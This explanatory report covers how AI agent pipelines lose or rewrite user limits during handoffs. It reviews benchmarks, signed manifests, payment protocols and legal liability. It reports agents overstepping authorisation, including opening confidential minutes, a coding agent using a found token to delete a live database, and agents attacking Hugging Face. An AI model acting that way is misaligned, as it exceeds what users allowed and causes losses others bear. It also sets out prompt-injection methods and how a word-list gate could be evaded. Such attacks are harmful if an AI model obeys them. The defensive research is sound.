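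On 1,248 test workflows, the controller caught all 1,008 that overstepped, while the best simpler method missed 509. Zhang and colleagues designed these tests around the same rules that the controller enforces, so the perfect score mainly shows that the software does what they intended. In a separate, more informative test using plans written by a language model, the controller blocked 207 of the 223 unauthorised steps it reached (92.8 per cent) and no legitimate ones. However, the researchers included only steps with a clear right answer. The controller's current version also blocks any step that combines results from several earlier ones, and a supervisor's work often involves such steps.

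The controller also needs a prior step that turns the user's request into a grant. In *MasDrift*, a policy-writing model does this, and the step is unusually easy there because every task comes with an explicit limit.

### When the user hasn't stated the limit

Users often leave limits unsaid. Someone who asks for a summary of a quarterly report doesn't usually add that the agent should stay out of the board's confidential minutes. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, from November 2026, tests single agents on 648 tasks with unstated limits like this. Each task has a legitimate way to finish and a tempting shortcut or extra step that a sensible professional would avoid. In one illustration, an agent summarises the report for the marketing team as requested, while another notices a reference to a board meeting, opens the minutes and adds the unpublished budget plans to its email.

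On the November benchmark, the six models that completed the most tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five Qwen models, overstepped in 43 to 61 per cent of runs. In *MasDrift*, single agents overstepped in 0.4 per cent of tasks. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the November benchmark counts reading unnecessary data as a violation, the most common kind for every model, while *MasDrift* counts mainly irreversible actions such as payments and emails. The November researchers also designed their tasks to tempt agents to overstep. Their automatic filter accepted a task only if agents overstepped in at least two of eight trial runs, and tasks that repeatedly failed the filter went to human review. They describe the benchmark as a stress test, so its rates don't estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary work.

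The comparison suggests that *MasDrift*'s low rates for single agents depend on users stating what they have reserved for themselves. Agents could usually have avoided overstepping in the November tasks, too. For 86 per cent of those tasks, at least one of up to 32 attempts by eight models succeeded without a violation.

Separating planning from doing seems to have had opposite effects on violations in the two benchmarks. In *MasDrift*, adding supervisors increased both completion and violations. In the November study, having one stage plan and another carry out the plan reduced Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's violation rate from 61 to 8 per cent, but among the runs that stayed within the limits, the share that completed the task fell from 94 to 23 per cent. In both studies, agents that got more done also overstepped more. Sol was an exception, completing almost every task in *MasDrift*'s hierarchies and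 rarely overstepping. The November study didn't test subagents, so it can't show whether delegation makes unstated limits harder to respect.

Re-anchoring should help less with unstated limits, because the original request may not settle whether an action is allowed. The best evidence on this comes from coding, which *MasDrift* left out. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that compares risky actions with the user's own messages. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so they can't lead it to a bad decision. Inside a subagent, the orchestrator's brief replaces the user's message, which makes any delegated task "look fully authorized". The classifier therefore also checks the task when the orchestrator hands it over.

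A version of the classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had done more than the user authorised, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. In one case, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite other people's work.

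## Can signing and checking a handoff protect the request?

Re-anchoring keeps the user's limits away from the agents that might rewrite them. But many systems have to send those limits along with the task, so the handoff needs protection from careless rewriting and deliberate tampering.

### Where an attacker can change the request

An attacker can change a request by altering the finished handoff or by planting text where the rewriter will read it, such as in an invoice or a forwarded email. A signature can reveal only changes to the finished handoff, because planted text makes the handoff wrong before the system signs it.

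A finished handoff may pass through a relay, a queue or a tool that shortens it, and any of these could turn the user's rule into advice. Encryption between services doesn't prevent this, because each encrypted connection ends at the service that receives the message. A legitimate relay can read the text, rewrite it and send it on over another encrypted connection.

### A signed list of requirements

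The most detailed test of signed handoffs is *Signed but Not Safe*, from November 2026. Chen and colleagues (not the group that trained image-prompt rewriters) replaced the usual brief with a *manifest*, which lists each of the user's requirements both as a word-for-word quote and as a condition that software can check.

In the payments example, the user wrote, "Prepare Friday's vendor payments, none above 5,000 dollars, and send nothing until I approve." For the approval rule, the orchestrator could write the quote "send nothing until I approve" and the condition

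(sent = 1) → (approved = 1),

which is false only when the payments go out without approval. Ordinary software then does the rest:

1. It drops the item unless the quote appears word for word in the request. An invented line such as "The user has approved this batch" would fail here.
2. It drops the item if the condition uses anything except a few permitted operations, such as "equals", "at most", "and" and "if … then".
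3. It adds a task identifier and a one-time code, which tie the manifest to this task.
4. It writes the manifest *m* in a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no stray spaces, so that the same content always produces the same bytes. It signs those bytes with a private key that no model ever sees.
5. When the manifest arrives, the receiving software checks the signature before any agent starts work. If a single character of *m* has changed, the signature no longer matches and the task stops.
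6. When the agents propose a final decision, the software tests it against every condition. If one fails, the agents get one chance to repair the decision. If it still fails, the system does nothing, which Chen and colleagues call abstaining.

Suppose a relay softens the approval rule on the way to the payments subagent. The signature no longer matches, so the subagent never starts. If the manifest arrives intact but the subagent proposes to send the payments anyway, the decision has sent = 1 and approved = 0, and the software rejects it. For this to work, the value of "approved" has to come from a record that only the user can change. If a model fills it in, the model can approve its own payments. (This problem didn't arise in the experiment, where the agents were supposed to choose every value in the decision.)

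The quote check can't confirm that the condition means the same as the quote. The right condition for the ceiling is amount ≤ 5000, but an orchestrator could copy the user's words exactly and put amount ≤ 50000 next to them. The software would still sign the item because the quote is genuine.

### What happened with a small model

Chen and colleagues wrote 48 artificial office requests about IT access, finance approvals and new vendors. Each asked the agents to choose values for three settings, subject to two firm requirements, such as a rule that a vendor's remote access must stay off if a security review is on. The requests also contained preferences, background sentences and a withdrawn rule. The preferences always conflicted with one of the requirements, so an agent that had lost the requirement would tend to break it.

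Only the orchestrator read the request. It wrote the handoff for two workers and a "merger" agent. The workers proposed values for different settings, and the merger combined the proposals into a final decision. The researchers tested plain text, a structured handoff in JSON, and manifests with and without a signature. In another version, a language model checked the decision against the structured handoff and could make the system abstain. The researchers registered their main hypotheses before running any models.

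In the three kinds of attack, a relay altered one requirement in transit, a false note reached one of the workers, or a false note told the merger that the requirement was only advisory. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B, a small open model, committed a decision that broke at least one of the user's original requirements. The last column shows how often it committed a fully correct decision without an attack.

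| Handoff | Violations, no attacker (%) | Altered in transit (%) | False note to a worker (%) | False note to the merger (%) | Correct, no attacker (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 62.5 | 91.7 | 75.0 | 60.4 | 37.5 |
| Structured | 56.2 | 91.7 | 64.6 | 52.1 | 43.8 |
| Structured, checked by a model | 18.8 | 52.1 | 16.7 | 18.8 | 35.4 |
| Unsigned manifest, checked by code | 14.6 | 79.2 | 14.6 | 12.5 | 47.9 |
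| Signed manifest, checked by code | 14.6 | 0.0 | 14.6 | 12.5 | 43.8 |

Structure alone made little difference. Without an attacker, structured handoffs led to violations in 27 of 48 tasks (56.2 per cent) and free text in 30 (62.5 per cent). When a non-malicious relay shortened the handoff to 120 words, violations rose to 75 per cent with free text but stayed at 56.2 per cent with structured handoffs. Separate fields seem to have protected the requirements from being dropped during shortening, but they gave no protection against deliberate rewriting. The corrupted audience lists in *Facts Without Rules* failed in much the same way.

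When there was no attacker, the signed manifest reduced violations from 56.2 to 14.6 per cent, but it didn't produce more correct decisions than the structured handoff. Instead, the system abstained in 39.6 per cent of runs, and in another 2.1 per cent the orchestrator failed to produce a usable manifest. This is probably a good trade for payments, because someone can release a delayed payment the next morning but may not be able to recover one that has gone out. It would be less attractive for a task where doing nothing is also harmful.

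Averaged over the three attacks, violations fell from 69.4 per cent with structured handoffs to 9.0 per cent with signed manifests. About half of this fall came from tampering in transit, where the design guarantees the result because any altered manifest fails the signature check. Most of the other half came from the software catching violations that Qwen would largely have committed even without an attack. The false notes hardly changed Qwen's behaviour. With structured handoffs, it broke requirements in 64.6 and 52.1 per cent of runs under the two false-note attacks, compared with 56.2 per cent without a false note.

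When a relay altered an unsigned manifest, the software tested the decision against the forged condition, and violations reached 79.2 per cent. With a signed manifest, violations fell to zero, but the system also completed none of those tasks. An attacker who can alter messages can therefore still stop the work.

A signed message also can't be summarised, because even a harmless change to the wording breaks the signature. In the experiment, the benign relay caused the system to reject only 2.1 per cent of signed manifests, but it was instructed to keep the original format. An ordinary summariser would probably cause many more rejections.

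### Models that need less help

Even without an attacker, Qwen3-8B made so many mistakes that almost any check would have helped. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated parts of the experiment on 36 tasks with each of two other open models, and on 12 tasks with GPT-5.6-luna, the low-cost version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

| Model | Structured, no attacker (%) | Signed, no attacker (%) | Structured, altered in transit (%) | Signed, altered in transit (%) |
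|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.2 | 14.6 | 91.7 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.8 | 11.1 | 83.3 | 0.0 |
| gemma-4-12b | 8.3 | 16.7 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 0.0 | 8.3 | 58.3 | 0.0 |

The results for GPT-5.6-luna are the best evidence against using signed manifests everywhere. With structured handoffs, the model violated no requirements and completed every task correctly, both without an attacker and when a worker received a false note. With a signed manifest, it broke a requirement in 1 of 12 tasks. Chen and colleagues treat these runs as exploratory, and zero violations in 12 tasks is compatible with a true rate of about a quarter. But the two larger samples point in the same direction. If a model already keeps requirements reliably, almost the only reason to use a signed manifest is to protect against tampering.

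A manifest can add violations because the software enforces whatever the orchestrator wrote. Suppose the orchestrator leaves out the approval rule and turns "Friday's vendor payments" into a condition that the payments must go out on Friday. A subagent that cautiously leaves the batch in draft would then fail the check, and the repair step would push it to send the payments. With a plain structured handoff, there would be no such check, and the batch would stay in draft.

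Some models also had difficulty writing conditions in the required format. gpt-oss-20b produced no usable manifest in 8 of 36 tasks. Without an attacker, it made correct decisions 63.9 per cent of the time with signed manifests, against 97.2 per cent with structured handoffs. Part of this gap came from a formatting quirk in the model's output that the researchers' software didn't handle, so a better implementation might narrow it.

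This experiment did not include GPT-5.6 Sol or any other flagship model. Sol may do worse than its cheaper relative, since it often left the user's constraint out of its briefs in *MasDrift*. But the orchestrators in this experiment had an easier task than those in *MasDrift*, because they were explicitly told to include every requirement.

### Should code or another model do the checking?

Software can test a condition in microseconds, but someone first has to write the condition in code. If a language model worked equally well, it would be more convenient, because it can check a decision against requirements written in ordinary sentences.

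To compare software checks with model checks, Chen and colleagues had a model check the same decisions as the software, using the same signed manifest. The model's answers did not affect what happened next. In the runs with false notes, Qwen's first decision broke one of the user's requirements 61 times. The software flagged 78.7 per cent of these decisions and the model flagged 59.0 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval for the difference: 6.7 to 34.4 percentage points). On 28 acceptable decisions, the model's false-alarm rate was 42.9 percentage points higher than the software's.

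The software did exactly what the orchestrator's manifest required. It missed the 13 violations because that manifest was wrong or incomplete. When the researchers supplied a correct manifest instead, no violation got through in any of the conditions.

The advantage of code looks smaller in the first table, where each kind of checker decided what happened. With false notes, the model checker let through violations in 16.7 and 18.8 per cent of runs, not far above the software checker's 14.6 and 12.5 per cent. It did much worse with tampering in transit (52.1 per cent), because it checked the decision against the altered handoff. Even a perfect model checker would have this weakness unless it could also see the original request or verify a signature. With gpt-oss-20b, adding a model checker left violations under tampering unchanged at 83.3 per cent.

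The model checker also used more tokens than the signed manifest. It used about 1.5 times as many as an unchecked structured handoff, while the manifest used 1.25 times as many, including the tokens for a model run only for comparison. A stronger checking model or a better prompt might catch more violations, but Chen and colleagues tested neither. With the two other open models, there were too few violations for a useful comparison.

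Code can also enforce only requirements that can be written as conditions. It can enforce a ceiling of 5,000 dollars, or an approval rule if there is a reliable record of approvals, but not "keep the tone friendly" or "use discretion". A practical system might use code for amounts, recipients and approvals and leave the rest to a model or a person, but the experiment didn't test this combination.

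The downstream model can fail even when it receives the correct requirements. With the correct manifest and no attacker, Qwen's share of correct decisions rose from 43.8 to 60.4 per cent, but the system abstained in the remaining 39.6 per cent of cases because the model couldn't find an acceptable decision, even after a repair. Many of the violations in the table were therefore probably failures to follow the requirements, which a better handoff would not have prevented.

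### One planted line before the signature

The remaining weakness is the step where the orchestrator turns the request into a manifest. Chen and colleagues attacked this step by planting one line of text in the material the orchestrator read. The table shows the violations that followed and the effect of a further safeguard, which they call a gate.

| Model | Signed, no attacker (%) | Signed, planted line (%) | Structured, planted line (%) | Signed with gate, planted line (%) | Harmless requests the gate refused (%) |
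|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6 | 37.5 | 79.2 | 0.0 | 45.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1 | 63.9 | 72.2 | 0.0 | 11.1 |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7 | 97.2 | 97.2 | 0.0 | 22.2 |

In every violation with a signed manifest, the signature was valid, but the manifest was already corrupt when the software signed it. Checking that quotes were genuine also didn't help enough, because the planted line was part of the text the orchestrator had received, and a quote from it passed the check.

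GPT-5.6-luna's violations rose too, to 75 per cent with both structured handoffs and signed manifests. It had done well against false notes, but not against text planted before it wrote the handoff. With Qwen, signed manifests still did considerably better than structured handoffs, mostly because the software caught breaches of requirements that the planted line hadn't affected.

The gate runs after the orchestrator has written the manifest and before the software signs it. Its most important test is for completeness. It searches the user's text for sentences with words such as "must", "only" and "never", and blocks signing unless a valid item in the manifest covers each one. If the planted line has made the orchestrator drop a requirement, the original sentence remains in the request without an item to cover it. When Chen and colleagues applied the gate to the recorded runs, it stopped every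 violation the planted line had caused.

Refusing harmless requests did less damage than the last column suggests. With Qwen, the gate refused 22 of the 48 requests in which nobody had planted anything. Of those 22, seven would have ended in a violation, 11 had already ended without a decision, and only four would have produced a correct decision. With gemma-4-12b, the gate refused eight requests and lost no correct decisions. It also removed most of the violations that occurred without an attacker.

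Its success against planted text is less impressive than the zeros in the table make it look, though. The attacks used three fixed templates, and the researchers took some of the gate's word lists from those templates. All the requests came from one generator and used similar sentences. An attacker who knew the word lists could try to avoid those words. Chen and colleagues present the result as a best case.

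Ordinary language would also cause problems. The payments request contains none of the words on the gate's list of obligation words. A person would understand "none above 5,000 dollars" and "send nothing until I approve", but the completeness test wouldn't detect it if the manifest omitted them. Another test requires an obligation word in every quoted requirement, so the gate wouldn't sign even a perfect manifest for this request. A longer word list would help with this example, but people phrase prohibitions in many other ways.

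Chen and colleagues recommend two other precautions, which they didn't test. The orchestrator could take requirements only from text known to come from the user, which would exclude invoices and forwarded emails. For irreversible actions, the system could also show the user the list of requirements before signing it. This is more work for the user, but a list of two or three rules is much easier to check than a long brief, and only the user knows what is missing from it.

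### What A2A signs

Agents from different developers increasingly communicate through shared protocols, some of which already use signatures. Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol governed by the Linux Foundation, lets agents find one another and exchange tasks. Each agent publishes an "agent card" that gives its name, address and skills. Signing the card is optional under the A2A specification. Much as with manifests, software puts the card in a standard form and signs it, and another agent can then check that nobody has changed it since.

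A valid signature on an agent's card doesn't show that the agent is trustworthy. In the developer guide *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare (2026) distinguishes the integrity of the card from the identity behind it. After checking the signature, a developer still has to decide whether to delegate work to the organisation that holds the key.

A signature on the card also doesn't cover the request. A2A requires production systems to use encrypted connections and receiving servers to authenticate every request, but Chen and colleagues point out that the protocol defines no integrity fields for the messages themselves. An approved agent in the middle of a chain can therefore receive a task over a secure connection, reword it and send it on. The next agent can verify who sent the new message, but it can't use an A2A signature to check whether the original contained the approval rule.

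A2A lets an agent that needs permission pause its task and pass the request back up the chain, eventually to a person. Ghumare notes that pausing a task doesn't authorise anything by itself, and that permission for one interruption shouldn't carry over to later messages. In the payments example, the subagent could use this feature to reach the user before sending anything, but it will only do so if the handoff, or another rule it has been given, requires approval.

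### What AP2 signs

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), for purchases by shopping agents, comes closer to signing what the user wants. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two signed documents. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy a particular set of items, and a Payment Mandate authorises the payment. The merchant signs the final checkout, and both mandates include a *hash* of it, a short code computed from its full text. If someone tries to apply the payment to a different checkout, the codes don't match and the payment fails.

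When the user is present, they see the final purchase and approve it on a screen that no language model controls. When they are away, they sign a set of limits in advance, such as a budget, and the agent later signs the purchase with its own key. The merchant and payment companies must then use ordinary code to check the purchase against those limits. This is the same basic idea as a signed manifest with checkable conditions.

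AP2 has the same weak point. The shopping agent works out what the user wants and then writes the contents of the mandates, and the specification leaves how it does this "outside of the scope". It also doesn't cover delegation from one shopping agent to another. If someone asks for running shoes for wide feet and the agent puts an ordinary pair into the mandate, every signature on the purchase can still be valid.

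AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes one safeguard against this. If the user will be away, the agent must first repeat back what it believes it should buy and get the user's approval. Like showing the user a manifest before signing it, this depends on the user noticing that "wide" has disappeared.

Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) examined the protocol systematically in *Beyond the Mandate* and listed 48 threats. They rated eight as high-risk in at least one way of setting up the protocol. The mandates don't protect product catalogues, tool results or messages between agents, all of which shape a purchase before anyone signs it. An attacker can therefore influence what the agent puts into the mandate without tampering with the signatures. The researchers demonstrated attacks for all eight high-risk threats, but on a system they had built themselves, because no complete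 public version of AP2 was available to test.

In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) measured how often text in a product description could produce this result. They tried three kinds of attack on the Gemini Flash-Lite models that AP2's sample agents use by default. Attempts to make the agent fetch another person's payment details succeeded 90 per cent of the time, and attempts to make it put something in the cart that didn't match what the user had seen succeeded 56 per cent of the time.

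The remaining attack succeeded 73.3 per cent of the time and is harder to defend against, because the planted text was a factual claim about a product rather than an instruction. The claim led the agent to choose a more expensive item over a cheaper one. The price and description in the cart matched the merchant's listing, so there was no discrepancy for software to detect. All 17 Google models tested were vulnerable to this attack. One of the two models from other companies was also vulnerable, but the attack succeeded against the other only 1.2 per cent of the time, which suggests that training can make a model more resistant.

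Louck and colleagues also built a defence that treats the signed request as granting the agent limited powers. It stops the agent from naming another person's account and compares each item in the cart with the listing the user saw. These checks blocked the two attacks that leave a discrepancy, without blocking any legitimate purchases. Against the third attack, the defence can only flag spending the user didn't authorise and ask for confirmation, which interrupts some legitimate purchases.

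A stated budget removes that drawback, because the software can compare the price with it. AP2 already has a place for such limits, but Louck and colleagues found that the sample agent for users who are present leaves it empty. They also found that the protocol's software treats an empty list of limits as having no violations. If someone asks for shoes under 80 dollars, AP2 can therefore enforce that limit only if the shopping agent writes it down.

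## Who is accountable when a rewritten instruction causes harm?

Suppose the payments subagent sends Friday's batch without the user's approval. The batch includes a fake invoice for 4,800 dollars that the user would have rejected, and the firm can't get the money back. As PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can't Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) explains, US law provides no way to hold an AI agent legally responsible, so a person or a company has to bear the loss. Five parties could bear it. One is the deployer, the business that uses the system, which here is the user's employer.

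| Party | What it knew | What it controlled | What it could have prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The approval rule, but not the wording of the brief | The request | Very little, unless the system displayed the brief |
| Deployer | That agents sometimes overstep | Access to the bank account | The payment, by having a person release it at the bank |
| Builder of the pipeline | How its agents brief one another | Handoffs, tools and checks | Both the loss of the rule and the payment |
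| Provider of the rewriter | How often its model drops constraints, if it tested this | The model's training | Some lost rules |
| Provider of the downstream model | How often its model disobeys, if it tested this | The model's training | Some disobedience, but not the loss of a rule its model never received |

The builder has the most control, and it may be the only party that can test the whole combination. In *MasDrift*, hierarchies led by GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped far more often when a cheaper model filled the lower positions. A provider that tested only its own model would miss this. Xu and colleagues argue that companies generally decide what to deploy by testing models individually.

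One company can also fill several of these roles. Google ran every step that produced Gemini's pictures of people, and OpenAI supplied both the agent and the models in the Codex deletions. People who complained about either incident didn't need to know which component had failed.

### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described the general problem in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). Many people contribute to a computer system, so when it causes harm, each person's share can look too small to deserve blame. Nissenbaum called this the problem of "many hands", a phrase from political theory. She worried that people would have little reason to prevent failures if nobody had to answer for them.

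*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an accident in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent working in a test environment ran into a problem with its login credentials, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume that held the live database. Cursor made the agent, Anthropic made the model, a cloud company accepted the token, and PocketOS had a powerful token in a file the agent could read, so each company could blame another.

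Handoffs make blame harder to assign because the agent that breaks a rule may never have received it. When Li and Wang studied bank agents that dropped facts about customers, they concluded that "the component that violates is not the component that failed". They also write that no individual component acted wrongly. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes a case where this seems right. A financial firm has to keep its advisers' confidential information away from its traders. The advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to the trading agent, whose answer may contain related information. Each agent has followed its own rules, but the advisory agent may now hold information that the firm was supposed to keep apart.

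A person may still have acted wrongly. In Li and Wang's experiment, somebody decided that the deciding agent would receive only a free-text report. In a real bank, identifiable people would make that design decision, and they could instead require certain fields or keep the original records available. Nissenbaum also thought that the problem of many hands called for clearer standards of care and for strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness) for defective software.

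Blame can also fall on one person who had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared this to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technical system. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, where public accounts focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the systems they had to work with.

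In an agent system, the person in this position is usually whoever clicks "approve". Kaptein and colleagues warn that a reviewer with too much context to read and little time may just rubber-stamp the request, and Anthropic's finding that users approve nearly all permission prompts suggests that this is common. Rewriting makes the problem worse if a model also writes the confirmation request. If the payments user sees "Process Friday's batch?" and thinks it means preparing the drafts, the log will still show that the user approved the payments.

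### What if the agents were people?

Agency law has rules for human agents who delegate work. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), taken from an influential summary of US common law, defines a *principal* as the person on whose behalf an agent acts. An agent may appoint a subagent only with authority to do so, and is then responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct.

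Suppose the firm's owner gives the payments request to an outside bookkeeper, who brings in an assistant and says only, "Process Friday's vendor payments under 5,000 dollars." The assistant pays the vendors. An agent has *actual authority* to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has communicated. The owner had told the bookkeeper the opposite, so the bookkeeper had no permission to pass on and is accountable to the owner.

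If the bookkeeper did pass on the approval rule and the assistant ignored it, the assistant has breached the duty to follow lawful instructions, but the bookkeeper is still responsible to the owner for the assistant's conduct. The owner doesn't have to find out which of them was at fault. The bookkeeper and the assistant can settle that between themselves.

Agency law doesn't apply directly to AI agents. The Restatement defines an agent as a person who consents to act for the principal, and *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that software doesn't consent to anyone's control in this way. An AI agent also has no money to pay compensation and can't owe a duty of loyalty, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the law has to place the duty on someone else, such as the deployer.

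The analogy doesn't settle who corresponds to the bookkeeper. If the orchestrator is just the firm's tool, the firm itself has in effect briefed the assistant badly and bears the loss. If the builder promised to carry out the firm's instructions, the builder looks much more like the bookkeeper. Legal scholars have raised related questions. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of this literature, describes Lior's concern about identifying an AI agent's principal and Kolt's about determining the scope of its authority.

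It is also unclear when a user has authorised a subagent. Someone who turns on a mode that delegates work has arguably agreed to delegation, but many users probably don't know that their request will pass to another agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) raises the further problem that agents can create new agents while they work. The person responsible for one agent may already be unable to follow what it does at machine speed, and must also answer for all the others acting under its authority.

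Agency law is more useful for the firm's relations with outsiders. An agent has *apparent authority* if an outsider reasonably believes that it may act for the principal and the belief comes from something the principal did. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies this to customer-service chatbots. A company gives its chatbot an official role and a branded window, so customers can reasonably rely on what it tells them, whatever the company's private instructions were. By the same reasoning, a vendor who doesn't know that an orchestrator left out a spending limit can reasonably rely on a purchase order from the firm's official purchasing agent.

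### What courts have decided so far

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that after Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Air Canada's chatbot told him he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. No such policy existed. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, which the tribunal member called "a remarkable submission". Out-Law News, a legal news service, reports that Air Canada also argued that the chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal still found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation.

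The chatbot had, in effect, badly rewritten a correct policy, and the company was held liable for the rewrite even though the original was one click away. But the award was small, and the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts. The case also differs from the payments example, because Moffatt was an outsider misled by the deployer's software, while in the payments example the deployer is the victim and the question is whether it can recover the money from its suppliers.

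Astris Law's *AI agent liability* describes a 2020 Singapore case, *Quoine v B2C2*, in which trading algorithms made contracts at about 250 times the market price. The court refused to undo the trades on the ground of mistake, and looked at what the programmer knew to decide what the software's owner had known. That approach works for a program that always does the same thing with the same input. It is harder to apply when a language model writes each handoff afresh, because no programmer knew what the handoff would contain.

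Newer cases concern agents more directly, but none decides who pays for a bad handoff. Perplexity's shopping agent logged in to people's Amazon accounts at their request. In March 2026, a US court temporarily blocked it because Amazon hadn't given permission, even though the users had, PYMNTS reported. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the order on August 4. Vaughn, in *The 9th Circuit’s Browser Analogy Leaves a Liability Vacuum*, interprets this as making users, not AI developers, liable for what agents do. That seems too broad, because the dispute was about access to Amazon's site, and lifting a temporary ban doesn't settle who pays when an agent misunderstands its user.

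In November, California sued OpenAI over its agents' alleged actions during testing. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) reports the allegation that 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and carried out 17,600 actions over two and a half days. The state wants civil penalties and stronger safeguards. The case could clarify what developers owe to outsiders, but OpenAI was running the agents itself, so there was no separate deployer to share the blame.

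Regulators also seem unwilling to blame the software. Brinsa reports that US Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson has refused to treat AI agents as independent actors. So far, courts and regulators have mostly agreed that someone must be held responsible for what an agent does, but have said much less about how to divide liability among several companies.

### European law in December 2026

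The EU's AI Act divides duties among the companies that contribute to an AI system, but mostly for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants. The EU amended these rules in July 2026 (text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its models and tools must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. If another company turns an existing system into a high-risk one, Article 25(2) requires the original provider to cooperate and disclose known limitations and failure modes, unless it had clearly ruled out such uses.

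These duties could be valuable for a hiring system with an orchestrator, because a supplier that knew its model often dropped constraints from briefs would have to disclose that failure. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also adds fines for breaching both provisions. But it postpones most of the high-risk rules, including Article 25, until December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act's separate duties for makers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and include giving documentation to companies that build on those models.

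None of this would get the payments firm its money back. Paying vendors isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the Act relies on regulators and fines instead of compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), provides compensation for damage caused by defective products, including software. It applies to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. Member states have until December 9 of that year to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Injured people have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe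 as people are entitled to expect.

Several of its rules fit chains of models well:

- The manufacturer of the whole product is liable for damage from a defective component that it integrated. The component's manufacturer can be liable too.
- If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any one of them. That company can then try to recover a share from the others.
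- Once a claimant has shown that a claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court can also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely.

The rule on evidence could matter a great deal, because a user normally can't see the handoffs. But it covers only evidence that the defendant has. A company that never stored its handoffs has none to disclose, so it could benefit from keeping poor records, unless courts apply the presumption about technical complexity when records are missing.

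A component manufacturer has a defence if the defect is attributable to the design of the larger product. The provider of a downstream model could use this defence when a pipeline gives the model incomplete briefs. The defence also covers defects attributable to instructions that the product's manufacturer gave the component's manufacturer, but "instructions" here probably means specifications agreed between companies, not a prompt that a model writes while the product is running.

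The Directive leaves out many of the losses that agents handling money can cause. Only natural persons can claim compensation under it, and only for death, injury, damaged property, lost data and the financial losses that result from these. It excludes data used for professional purposes and property used exclusively for them. Someone whose family photos disappeared in an accident like the Codex deletions could have a claim if the product was new enough to fall under the Directive. A company that lost its production database would have no claim under it, nor would a firm or consumer whose only loss was a mistaken payment.

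### The payments example under two sets of facts

In the first version of events, the orchestrator's brief omitted the approval rule, and the subagent followed the brief. In the second, the brief included the rule, but the subagent did not follow it. Both versions assume that the firm and its suppliers are in the United States, and that separate companies provided the pipeline and the two models.

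| Claim | The brief dropped the rule | The subagent ignored the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Firm against its bank | Weak | Weak |
| Firm against the builder | Fairly strong, subject to the contract | Fairly strong, subject to the contract |
| Builder against the rewriter's provider | Possible | Weak |
| Builder against the downstream model's provider | Weak | Possible |

The bank's position is the same in both versions. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that US states have adopted, covers most electronic payments between businesses. If the bank and the firm agreed on a reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith, the payment generally counts as the firm's own, even if nobody authorised it. The firm gave its payment system valid credentials, so the bank had no reason to object. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*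 (2026) describes the same difficulty with shopping agents, where a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

(Consumers have more protection against unauthorised transfers under US law, but it generally doesn't cover transfers by a person to whom they gave their card or password. Whether an AI agent counts as such a person is unsettled.)

The firm's best claim is against the builder. If the brief dropped the rule, the subagent would still have seen it had the builder attached the original request to every handoff. If the subagent ignored the rule, it could make the payment only because the builder had given it a payment tool that worked without a recorded approval. In either case, ordinary software that checked for the user's approval before any payment would have prevented the loss, so it is hard for the builder to blame either model for everything.

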